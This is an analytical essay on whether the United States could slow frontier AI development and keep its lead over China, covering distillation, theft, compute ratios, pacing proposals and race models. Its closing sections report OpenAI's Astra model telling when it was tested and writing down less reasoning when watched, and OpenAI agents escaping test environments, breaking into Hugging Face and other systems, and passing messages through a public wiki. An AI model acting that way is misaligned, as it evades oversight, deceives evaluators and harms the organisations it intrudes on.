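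Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new defences. Hiding a model's reasoning also protects coding less well than some other skills, because a customer who uses an AI agent to write software has to see the code and many of the agent's actions, and can check whether the code works. ChinaTalk points out that coding is where Chinese developers seem to have copied most and are closest to American ones. Coding is also among the most useful skills for building better AI.

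### Theft of secrets and model weights

A thief can take a model's weights or the knowledge of how to build it. Stolen weights would give a Chinese developer the model without the cost of training it. The developer would still need chips to run the model for many users, and would fall behind again when the American company released its next one. But a single theft could be serious if the model were very dangerous, because the Chinese government could use it for hacking within days.

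There is stronger evidence for the theft of technical knowledge about AI than for the theft of model weights. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI work, including how its data centres operate. Mahmood's evidence for the theft of weights is a 2025 report which claims that industry insiders believe foreign governments regularly steal them. That is hearsay, but a successful theft may leave little evidence.

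Companies can defend themselves by limiting who has access to the weights, watching for unusual transfers of data and vetting their staff. Mahmood points out that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degree in China, and warns that Chinese law obliges citizens to help their country's intelligence services. But vetting can easily go too far, because these researchers also do much of the work that keeps the United States ahead. If American companies treated all of them as possible spies, some would leave, perhaps for Chinese competitors, and legally take their knowledge with them.

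### Published research and copied ideas

Chinese developers can learn a lot without stealing or distilling anything. They read American papers, hire people who have worked in American companies and try to rebuild what they see in new products. Knowing that something is possible also helps, because a developer can then invest in it without worrying that it might never work. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small team of academics came close to reproducing it from limited public information. Several developers also built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first one.

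Developers that are behind can save money by waiting. According to ChinaTalk, American companies pay high prices for the newest training data and practice tasks, and suppliers often sell the same material to more buyers at lower prices a few months later.

American companies have already become more secretive. More secrecy would also hurt American researchers, who learn from papers by other American companies and universities, and from Chinese papers. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits Chinese developers with leading the world in research that makes models more efficient. American developers can use those methods too, and they have more chips to use them on.

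### How much is fast following worth?

The Institute for Progress has tried to separate the effect of distillation from that of compute. It uses the 16-to-one ratio and the historical relationship between compute and capability to calculate that American developers should be about 13 months ahead. It then estimates, from evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments, that distillation lets Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap that Epoch and others observe.

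Other estimates are similar. Hindustan Times reports that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates the American lead could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk estimates that fast following as a whole narrows the lead by slightly more than 6.5 months, since distillation is only one part of it.

The estimate is sensitive to the compute ratio. Sixteen is four doublings (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Applying the same rate to the other published ratios gives very different results:

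| Compute ratio | Source | Lead from compute alone | Left to explain if the real gap is 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | AI Futures Project | About 7.5 months | About 1 month |
| 11 to 1 | Anthropic | About 11 months | About 4.5 months |
| 16 to 1 | ChinaTalk (Institute for Progress) | About 13 months | About 6.5 months |

At a ratio of five to one, compute alone would nearly explain the observed gap, leaving little for distillation to explain. That ratio is older and the American advantage has probably grown since, so the bottom row is a better guide to late 2026. But the calculation shows how much the answer depends on the compute ratio, which nobody can measure directly.

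The evidence on distillation is limited too. DeepSeek's small model learned from another DeepSeek model, with no company trying to stop it. A developer trying to copy a closed American model gets less information, and may find it harder to improve a large model that is already good. DeepSeek's experiment could therefore overstate how much Chinese developers gain from distilling American models.

Chinese ingenuity may also explain part of the remainder. The researcher Kyle Chan testified to Congress that export controls and limited capital both constrain Chinese developers. These constraints give them a strong reason to use each chip well. Anthropic replies that finding more efficient methods itself takes compute. Chinese developers are therefore unlikely to overcome a 16-fold disadvantage through efficiency alone, but they could plausibly recover a month or two that way.

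### Six supposed Chinese advantages

Many Americans think China is catching up even though it stays months behind on most tests. When Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, none had a clear answer. Qian attributes much of the anxiety to six perceptions of Chinese strength, and argues that each is either misleading or largely irrelevant to frontier AI. Three concern what developers need to build AI (talent, electricity and data), and three concern how people use it (commercialisation, open-weight models and adoption).

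**Talent.** China trains a huge number of engineers, and some prominent researchers have returned from the United States. But of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and can't offer as many chips for experiments. The best reason for concern is that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and 80,000 Hours reports that a growing number stay there. This could matter a lot in ten years, especially if the United States makes immigration harder, but it would change little during a slowdown of a few months.

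**Electricity.** China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian is right that this isn't a real advantage yet. Industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power doesn't help developers who lack chips. Cheap power does let China run less efficient chips at a reasonable cost. Electricity could become a real advantage if Huawei solved its manufacturing problems while American towns kept blocking data centres.

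**Data.** Developers in both countries train on much the same material, despite China's state surveillance and population of more than a billion. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, and big Chinese platforms rarely share their data. Raw text also matters less than it did. Reinforcement learning needs specially designed tasks, and the industry that supplies them is more advanced in the United States. China may have an advantage in robotics, where its factories could provide useful data, but that data would do little for a chatbot or a hacking model.

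Chinese companies are good at turning AI into popular products, but they don't make much money from it. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, though ChatGPT has more than twice that number every week. The six leading Chinese companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Their low revenue is a weakness in the competition at the frontier, because developers pay for chips out of revenue and investment.

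The case for concern is stronger with open-weight models. For many businesses, a free Chinese model may be good enough even if it is six months behind. If many customers made that choice, American companies would have less money for chips, and their lead in compute could shrink. There isn't much sign of this so far. Anthropic says businesses use open-weight models less than closed ones, though it sells closed models itself. Free models also earn their Chinese developers little, which may be why some developers have started to keep their best work private.

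**Adoption** is probably the most serious of the six. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on the most capable models and China as betting on using cheaper, good-enough ones widely at home and abroad. Beijing's AI Plus programme aims to bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. If economic strength depends mainly on how widely a country uses a technology, as Ding argues, China could gain more from older models than the United States gains from newer ones.

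Qian warns against treating such plans as achievements, and a government target is poor evidence that a factory has changed how it works. But even if the programme succeeds, faster American progress on frontier AI would do little to counter it unless American companies also used AI more widely.

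## Would China take the lead if the United States slowed down?

A slowdown of a few months would probably shorten the American lead in AI but not end it. A complete halt could let China catch up within a year if Chinese developers kept their current pace. Most proposals fall between the two, and their effect depends mainly on what American developers would stop doing and how much of China's progress comes from following them.

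### What people have proposed

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down later, and didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), the letter makes three claims: AI companies are close to fully automating their own research, doing so would pose serious risks, and having the option to slow down is a good response.

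The signatories gave no specific evidence for these claims, so IFP looked for some. It found good evidence that AI is taking over more research work, but much less evidence on how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. IFP still favours preparing now, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand something cruder, such as a ban on data centres.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because models were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company without being told to. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models. But he now believes that "an extra year or two" of work on alignment, before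 models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree to limit the speed of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with China. American companies would need an exemption from antitrust law to agree on such limits, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* explains.

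Amodei wrote that unless China slows down too, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If they go further, he wrote, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". Qian quotes the passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation to slow it down instead. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait, during which the new model can still do safety and security research. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model and now plans to start in January, while smaller research projects continue, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

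### Four kinds of slowdown

People use "slowing down" for several policies that would affect the American lead differently:

- **A halt:** developers stop training more capable models. Everyone can keep using the existing ones.
- **A cap on research compute:** developers can use only a certain amount of computing power for research. They can use the rest to serve customers.
- **Limits on automated research:** developers restrict how far AI systems can help build their successors. Human researchers carry on.
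- **Delayed release:** developers build models as fast as before but wait longer before selling access to them.

IFP's version of pacing would limit automated research only under certain conditions. The government would identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move chips and staff to safety research or to new uses of existing AI. IFP points out that AI might still improve much faster under this policy than it does today.

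Amodei prefers limits on capability to limits on compute. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that under his proposal, regulators would block a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. He hasn't suggested specific thresholds, and they would be hard to set. AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's September podcast discussion *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Compute is easier to count, but a company could disguise the compute it uses for research as work for customers.

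How far a waiting period would set a company back depends on how much each new model speeds up research. If a new model would make research 20% faster, a company that waited 90 days to use it would fall about half a month behind where it would otherwise have been. If the model would double the speed of research, the company would fall about a month and a half behind. The setback is therefore small while AI contributes little to research, and grows as recursive self-improvement gets stronger.

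### A simple model of a shrinking lead

Suppose that the United States leads by *L* months, and that both countries currently make one month of progress per month. If the United States slows to a rate *f* while China advances at a higher rate *g*, China gains *g − f* months every month. The lead then lasts:

*L* / (*g − f*) months

A seven-month US lead is within the range of published estimates. If the United States slows to half speed (*f* = 0.5) and China continues at full speed (*g* = 1), that lead lasts 7 / 0.5 = 14 months.

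But China would slow down too if some of its progress depended on American progress. If half did, that half would fall to half speed, and China's overall rate would be 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75. The lead would then last 7 / 0.25 = 28 months.

These rates are assumptions, not measurements. The table shows how many months a seven-month lead would last with other assumptions.

| American speed | China doesn't depend on American progress | A quarter of China's progress depends on it | Half of China's progress depends on it |
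|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of full speed | 28 | 37 | 56 |
| Half speed | 14 | 19 | 28 |
| A quarter of full speed | 9 | 12 | 19 |
| Complete halt | 7 | 9 | 14 |

A smaller lead shortens all of these times in proportion. If the United States is only three months ahead and slows to half speed, China catches up in six months if none of its progress depends on American work, or in 12 months if half of it does.

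The model also shows that Amodei's limit is too strict if China's progress depends partly on American progress. Suppose American developers delay reaching some level of ability by 12 months. If China's progress is independent, China gets there first, because the delay is longer than the seven-month lead. If half of China's progress depends on American progress, China is delayed by six months as well, and the United States still gets there one month ahead. A seven-month lead would then allow a delay of up to 14 months.

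With a seven-month lead, the United States could gain Amodei's "extra year" and stay ahead only if about 40% of China's progress depended on American progress. For two extra years, the share would have to be about 70%. Amodei doesn't rely on this dependence alone, since he also wants to widen the lead through export controls and seek an agreement with China. But without the dependence, a wider lead or an agreement, seven months is too short for his "year or two."

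The model's 50% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured what share of China's progress depends on American work. IFP's distillation estimate covers how far behind Chinese developers would be without copying, not how much of their monthly progress comes from it.

The model also assumes that China slows down immediately, but Chinese developers could keep learning from American models that are already public. If those models let them continue at full speed for seven more months, the American lead would fall to three and a half months in that time. The remaining lead would last another 14 months at the slower rate, for a total of 21 months rather than 28.

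Catching up is also easier than pulling ahead, because a developer that has caught up has nothing left to copy. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it. In the example where half of China's progress depends on American work, China would slow to half speed once it caught up, the same rate as the United States. American developers could also speed up again at any time, if the law allowed it.

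### Restricting research or delaying release

ChinaTalk analysed what would happen to Chinese AI under two kinds of American slowdown in December 2026. In one, the United States limits either research compute or the use of AI to automate research. In the other, companies keep developing models at full speed but delay their release for safety tests.

ChinaTalk expects restrictions on research to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, mainly because a company can give up a lot of compute without falling very far behind.

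IFP estimates that each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months. At that rate, a cap that halved the compute American developers use would eventually shrink the US lead due to compute alone from 13 months to roughly ten. If Chinese developers still recovered 6.5 months through distillation, the United States would be about three months ahead.

Halving research compute again would eliminate the rest of the U.S. lead. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since Chinese developers would gain less from distillation as the gap narrowed. Still, a cap that halved U.S. research compute would probably leave the United States ahead, while one that cut it by three-quarters would be much riskier.

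Delaying the release of new models should reduce the American lead less than slowing their development would, and ChinaTalk suggests it might even widen the lead. Suppose Chinese developers gain about six months by following American ones. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it. American developers could keep using it for research in the meantime.

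If American companies had a seven-month lead and delayed releases by an extra six months, their best model on sale would be only about one month ahead of the best Chinese one. At first, anyone comparing public models would conclude that China had nearly caught up, even though the best unreleased American models were as far ahead as before. A government that started a release delay would need a way to measure those unreleased models, or it might abandon the policy in the mistaken belief that the American lead had shrunk.

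Delaying release also gives less protection. ChinaTalk doesn't count it as pacing, because AI continues to improve inside the companies. A dangerous model could still escape its developer's control during internal use. The companies would have much better AI than anyone else, and IFP warns that such a growing gap could concentrate power in their hands. People who defend computer systems would have to wait for the best tools unless companies gave them early access.

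ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate AI. This conclusion is more plausible for a release delay or a moderate cap than for a halt, which ChinaTalk didn't analyse in detail.

### Forethought's case for compute

In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that people worry about the US lead in research when its lead in compute matters more. American developers are only a few months ahead in research, but Parrack thinks the country is several years ahead in compute. His example of a slowdown is a cap on the compute used for research, with no limit on how widely people use AI.

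Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this gives it about 1.9 times the research speed if the two companies' models are equally capable. The speed advantage is smaller because, although more compute lets a company run more experiments at once, researchers often need the results of one experiment before they can design the next.

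His numbers fit a rule in which research speed grows with the square root of compute (√3.5 ≈ 1.87). If this rule holds, a company needs four times as much compute to double its speed. But the same rule makes a cap cheaper:

| Share of its compute the American company uses | Its speed compared with full speed | Its speed compared with the Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.9 times as fast |
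| 57% (twice the Chinese company's compute) | 76% | 1.4 times as fast |
| 50% | 71% | 1.3 times as fast |
| 29% (the same compute as the Chinese company) | 53% | Equally fast |

An American company could therefore give up more than two-thirds of its research compute and still match its Chinese counterpart. Parrack suggests the United States could instead spend twice as much compute on research as China does, which would let its lead grow, and use the rest for safety and security.

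If American companies really do research almost twice as fast as Chinese developers, as Parrack estimates, their lead should be growing quickly, but it has stayed at roughly seven months on average since 2023. Chinese developers probably make up the difference by copying. The estimate compares how fast each side can do research without copying, so the United States would get the full benefit only if it also stopped most of the copying.

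Even if China kept pace through copying, halving American research compute would not halve American speed. With *f* at 0.71 and China at full speed, a seven-month lead would last about 24 months, or about 48 months if half of China's progress depended on American work. The figures in the earlier example were 14 and 28 months because that example halved speed rather than compute.

Parrack also argues that compute matters after a model is finished. He estimates that the United States as a whole has nine times as much compute as China, so even if both countries had equally good models, it could run about nine times as many AI workers. It could assign several AI defenders to every Chinese AI attacker. If China used half its compute for research and an American company used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for other uses as China would ((9 − 0.5)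 / 0.5).

That argument is convincing for work that can be split among many copies of a model, such as checking millions of lines of code for known kinds of flaws. It is less convincing when the quality of the model matters more than the number of copies, since nine copies of a weaker model may all miss a flaw that one better model would find.

The American advantage in compute won't last forever either. The AI Futures Project thinks China may be able to make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing its export controls poorly, or in the late 2030s if it enforces them well. If the most important advances in AI come after that, China could be in a strong position. Parrack's argument therefore supports a slowdown of months or a few years much better than one of ten years. The argument would also be weaker if Washington sold China large numbers of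 advanced chips.

### Could a few months become decisive?

Critics of a slowdown fear that recursive self-improvement could make calculations based on today's rates useless. Suppose the United States moves at half speed for six months, and its lead falls from seven months to four. A Chinese company then automates its research and triples its speed. If the United States is still at half speed, the company gains two and a half months on it every month and catches up in about seven weeks, which is less time than Amodei's proposed waiting period.

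The danger is real, but staying at full speed wouldn't remove it. If American developers had kept their full speed and seven-month lead, the same Chinese breakthrough would let China catch up in three and a half months. That would give the United States about two more months to respond than if they had slowed down. Full speed would also make it more likely that an American company automated its research first, which is the main reason to hurry if a few months could decide the outcome.

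The evidence for a sudden acceleration is mixed. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests show progress speeding up with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. IFP also thinks that full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress, because developers could run short of data or find that skills models learn in mathematics and coding don't carry over to messier work.

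China's shortage of chips also makes a decisive breakthrough there less likely. Parrack's estimate implies that an American company using the same methods with 3.5 times the compute could again do research almost twice as fast. But the company would have to learn of the breakthrough in time and be free to respond.

The United States could prepare for a Chinese breakthrough while slowing down. IFP recommends that intelligence agencies collect more information on AI development abroad, and a law could let an agency lift limits quickly if China made a breakthrough. These measures would reduce the risk but not remove it, because a Chinese company might hide its progress. Even a short slowdown could be too risky for anyone who thinks a sudden acceleration is likely and would make a rival's lead permanent. The same person should also worry that an American company might lose control of its AI during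 such an acceleration.

### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

The less China depends on American work, the less an American slowdown would slow it down. Some Chinese developers already want to be more independent. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven, a Chinese news outlet reported that he thought copying Claude might let ByteDance keep closing the gap but would make it hard for the company to pull ahead. He may also have wanted to avoid trouble with Washington.

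American attempts to stop distillation could encourage this independence. They would also weaken one argument for an American slowdown, which is that China would slow down too because its developers copy American models. If the United States blocked copying, China would advance more slowly on its own, but an American slowdown would not slow it further.

Both are better for the United States than China developing AI independently at full speed. There is also little sign that China could keep up its current pace alone. AI Under Heaven says that Chinese developers have mostly used their own inventions to build products that imitate American ones, and that Chinese equivalents tend to appear four to six months after a new American model.

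China could also respond to an American slowdown by speeding up. The New Indian Express describes a theoretical model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader of a two-country race may pause while the follower sprints to take advantage. In the model, the follower stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but having fewer chips doesn't stop it.

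Chips still limit how much China could speed up. A Chinese company could double its research compute by using chips that now serve its customers. Under the square-root rule, its research would then be about 40% faster, and if the United States slowed to half speed, a seven-month American lead would last about eight months instead of 14. To go much faster, China would need more chips, and 80,000 Hours reports that about two-thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips by the end of 2027. The United States has more control over China's chip supply than over anything else in the model, if it enforces its export controls.

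### Theft

Theft could suddenly end the American lead, whatever pace American developers choose. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can distil the models or steal their weights and the secrets behind them. He says frontier AI companies are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign government and would probably need their own government's help.

A slowdown can raise this risk, but it can also lower it by giving companies time to improve security. Anthropic has used its delay partly for that purpose. Diario TI reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. According to Mynavi News, it has also started to require special computing clusters with restricted access for its most sensitive models.

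But a slowdown would also make a stolen model valuable for longer. At half speed, American developers would need 14 months to get as far ahead of a stolen model as they would in seven months at full speed. Release delays have a similar weakness, because companies would store very capable models for months before anyone outside could use them, and the models could be stolen during that time. Security should therefore improve before or during a slowdown, because delay alone would not protect the lead from theft.

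### Costs to American companies

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that if one company slows down alone, rivals can use every week of delay to release better models and attract its customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have let the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

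According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a larger share of Anthropic's lead over Google or OpenAI than of the American lead over China. Most customers who left Anthropic over such a delay would probably go to another American company, which would hurt Anthropic but not the country's position.

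A rule for all American companies would remove much of this problem, but customers could then turn to Chinese models. *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes how American start-ups have increasingly adopted Chinese open-weight models. They chose these models mainly for their low price, while American developers were moving at full speed. A slowdown could give more start-ups a reason to switch if the quality gap narrowed.

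ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors. A customer might keep using an older American model, or spend less on AI. If research compute were capped, companies could also use the spare chips to serve more customers. Demand for those chips is high. 80,000 Hours reports that Amazon doesn't expect to have enough computing power for its cloud customers in 2026 or 2027.

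Anthropic's own delay is too recent to show how much a slowdown hurts a company. Its shares rose 5% on the day it announced the delay, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. But one day's share price is weak evidence, especially since the company had released two new frontier models earlier that month. The effects should become clearer in 2027, when Anthropic has to compete without the model it would otherwise have trained in November.

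The national lead could shrink if American companies lost so much revenue that they bought fewer chips. This is more likely in a long halt, when investors might stop paying for new data centres, than in a delay of a few months.

### Could the United States end a slowdown?

A temporary limit might become permanent if leading companies benefit from it and lobby to keep it long after the reason for it has gone. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that regulation would protect Anthropic and other large companies from newcomers that can't afford to comply. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but doesn't want the industry to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

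Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies at the frontier, so most start-ups wouldn't have to comply. But a start-up that got close to the frontier would face the rules just as it became a serious competitor. The agency in charge could also be too cautious, since the public would blame it for an AI disaster more readily than for a medical discovery that came a year late.

Companies have ended their own pauses without much trouble. OpenAI, for example, stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 and then resumed it. But this is weak evidence about how easily legal limits could be lifted, because a company can reverse its own decision quickly, while Congress may take years to repeal a law.

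A 60- to 90-day waiting period ends by itself, so it is less likely to become a long halt than a ban that lasts until regulators are satisfied. But Amodei would let an agency extend the period, and repeated extensions could turn it into one. Congress could limit the number of extensions, or make the whole law expire after two years unless renewed.

Congress would also have to decide how much of the lead it was willing to give up. Qian's contacts in Washington couldn't say how large a lead would be enough, and Qian fears that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against any limit. A law could state in advance how far the lead may shrink before the limits end, but estimates of the lead would have to be much better than they are now. If officials believed the lead was nine months when it was three, they could lose it before they noticed.

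## Does racing itself make AI more dangerous?

Racing probably makes AI more dangerous, because a developer that fears losing has a reason to spend less time on safety. How much more dangerous depends on how close the nearest rival is and how bad it would be to lose to them. For the leading American developers, the nearest rival is usually another American company. A race between governments also creates a risk that the country falling behind will attack the other's AI projects while it still can.

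### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses the worry about safety as a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team can skip some safety precautions to go faster, and the fastest team wins. Only the winner's precautions matter, because the model assumes that the first powerful AI will transform the world.

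The model uses four quantities:

- **Capability (*c*)** is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*.
- **The capability range (*μ*)** is how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If *μ* is large, skill usually decides the race and cutting safety gains little. If *μ* is small, even a weak team can win by cutting safety.
- **Safety (*s*)** runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). It is also the probability that the winner's AI works as intended, so the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.
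- **Enmity (*e*)** is how much a team minds a rival winning. At 0 it doesn't care who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

Suppose two teams are racing, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both choose the same safety level, so each has a 50% chance of winning. One team then considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*.

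The cut raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Whichever team wins, its AI works with probability *s*, so winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, which makes the expected benefit of the cut *εse*/*μ*. The cost is that the team's own AI is more likely to fail if the team wins, which is worth *ε*/2. Neither team wants to change its safety level when the benefit equals the cost:

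*se*/*μ* = 1/2, so *s* = *μ*/(2*e*)

Safety can't exceed 1, so both teams take every precaution if *μ* is at least 2*e*.

With *μ* = 0.5 and enmity *e* = 1, the teams settle at a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If *e* falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. These percentages follow from the chosen inputs, so they aren't forecasts for real AI.

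The example with *e* = 1 also shows why the teams wouldn't stay safe. If both started with every precaution, a team that cut its safety by 0.01 would gain 0.02 in expected payoff from its better chance of winning and lose only 0.005 from the added risk. The other team has the same incentive, so the cuts continue until safety reaches 0.25. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.125, compared with 0.5 if both had kept every precaution, so both would gain from a rule that bound them equally.

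### Enmity, rivals and information

Lower enmity always makes the race safer in this model. If losing to China would mean there was "no day after tomorrow", as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, then American enmity is about 1, the highest value Armstrong and colleagues consider. A leader who believes this will accept more danger to win, which is rational in this model. The belief might be correct, but it raises the chance of disaster either way, so it is worth checking carefully before acting on it.

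More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, the safety level is *μ*/(*ne*). In the example with *e* = 1, five teams would choose a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

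The surprising result is that information makes the race more dangerous. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams with *μ* = 0.5.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster if *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 75% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 83% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 83% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the result depends on the gap between the best team and the next one, *Δ*. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team has to keep its own below *s* − *Δ* to overtake it, so winning is worth at most *s* − *Δ* to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore gives up if *Δ* is at least *se*, which lets the leader set its safety as high as *Δ*/*e* and still win. A leader with twice the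 lead can be twice as safe, up to full safety.

### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues leave out governments and several features of real AI development. Developers release many models rather than making a single choice and waiting for the result. They see some of their rivals' progress, can learn from each other's safety research and can change course after an accident. Customers may also pay more for a reliable product, so safety doesn't always mean slower progress or lower sales.

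A race with many rounds gives inspectors a chance to catch teams that take risks. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams share the market in each round in proportion to their speed, but a team that skips precautions earns nothing if someone finds out. If one of two equally fast teams doubles its speed by skipping precautions, its share rises from a half to two-thirds, so doing so raises its expected earnings for that round only if the chance of discovery is below 25%. This calculation leaves out the prize for finishing first, which would make the risk more tempting.

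A windfall clause, which is a promise to share extremely large profits from AI, could also help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the version of the Armstrong model in which everyone's capability is public. The clause should work much like lower enmity, because the losers would receive part of what the winner earned.

The most relevant update, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), models two companies that can watch each other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than AI development at full speed. There is no danger until the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any moment.

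In this model, a pause removes the danger only once safety research has caught up with AI. If AI is three months of full-speed development ahead, and safety research moves at half that speed, the companies have to wait six months.

Fudenberg and Koh find that companies race when the danger is low and slow down when it is high, even if no government forces them to. At levels in between, either outcome can last, because each company does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research and more patience about profits both make restraint more likely.

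However, the companies may accept far more danger than the public would. Suppose that racing would increase both companies' profits by 20% a year, but safety research advances only half as fast as AI does in a race. If the companies slowed down to match it, their profits would grow by 10% a year. In the model, both would then be better off slowing down only if racing carried a risk equivalent to about a 10% chance of disaster every year. They accept this much risk because they consider only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if companies also cared about the harm to everyone else.

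The two models lead to opposite conclusions about secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance is safest, but the teams in their model can't respond to what they learn. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond, and secrecy makes restraint harder because a company could build up a large lead before its rival noticed. This second model is closer to the AI industry in 2026, where developers often use new AI systems internally for months before releasing them, and it supports giving outside evaluators access to those systems.

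### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple race. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more right away, but added to the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

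The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 players. The most consistent was that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent just had. People also tended to take more risks when they were behind and fewer when they were ahead, but the effect of being ahead was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

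These later findings are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been, because researchers who look for many patterns will find some by chance. The experiment also differs from AI development because each player's risk fell only on that player, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone, including rivals. Still, the players' tendency to copy an opponent's risk-taking fits the worry that one careless company could make others less careful.

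### What companies did in 2026

The competitor clause in OpenAI's safety policy lets the company loosen its safeguards once a rival has launched a high-risk system without them (80,000 Hours, 2026). There is a reasonable case for this, since safeguards on a second dangerous system prevent less harm when one is already available. But the clause also means that one company's carelessness can lead another to cut safety, as happens between the teams in the Armstrong model. The clause is only a permission, so it doesn't show that OpenAI has relaxed any requirement because of a rival.

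The release of OpenAI's Astra model is also consistent with pressure to move fast. Testers found that about half the time the model could tell it was in a test, so its good behaviour might not continue outside one. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading. 80,000 Hours reports that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

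OpenAI also had trouble controlling its agents. Over the summer of 2026, some of them escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In other incidents, agents used a German software wiki as a message board, took American census data with access keys they found online, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics website in Australia. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned agent activity, according to Parrack.

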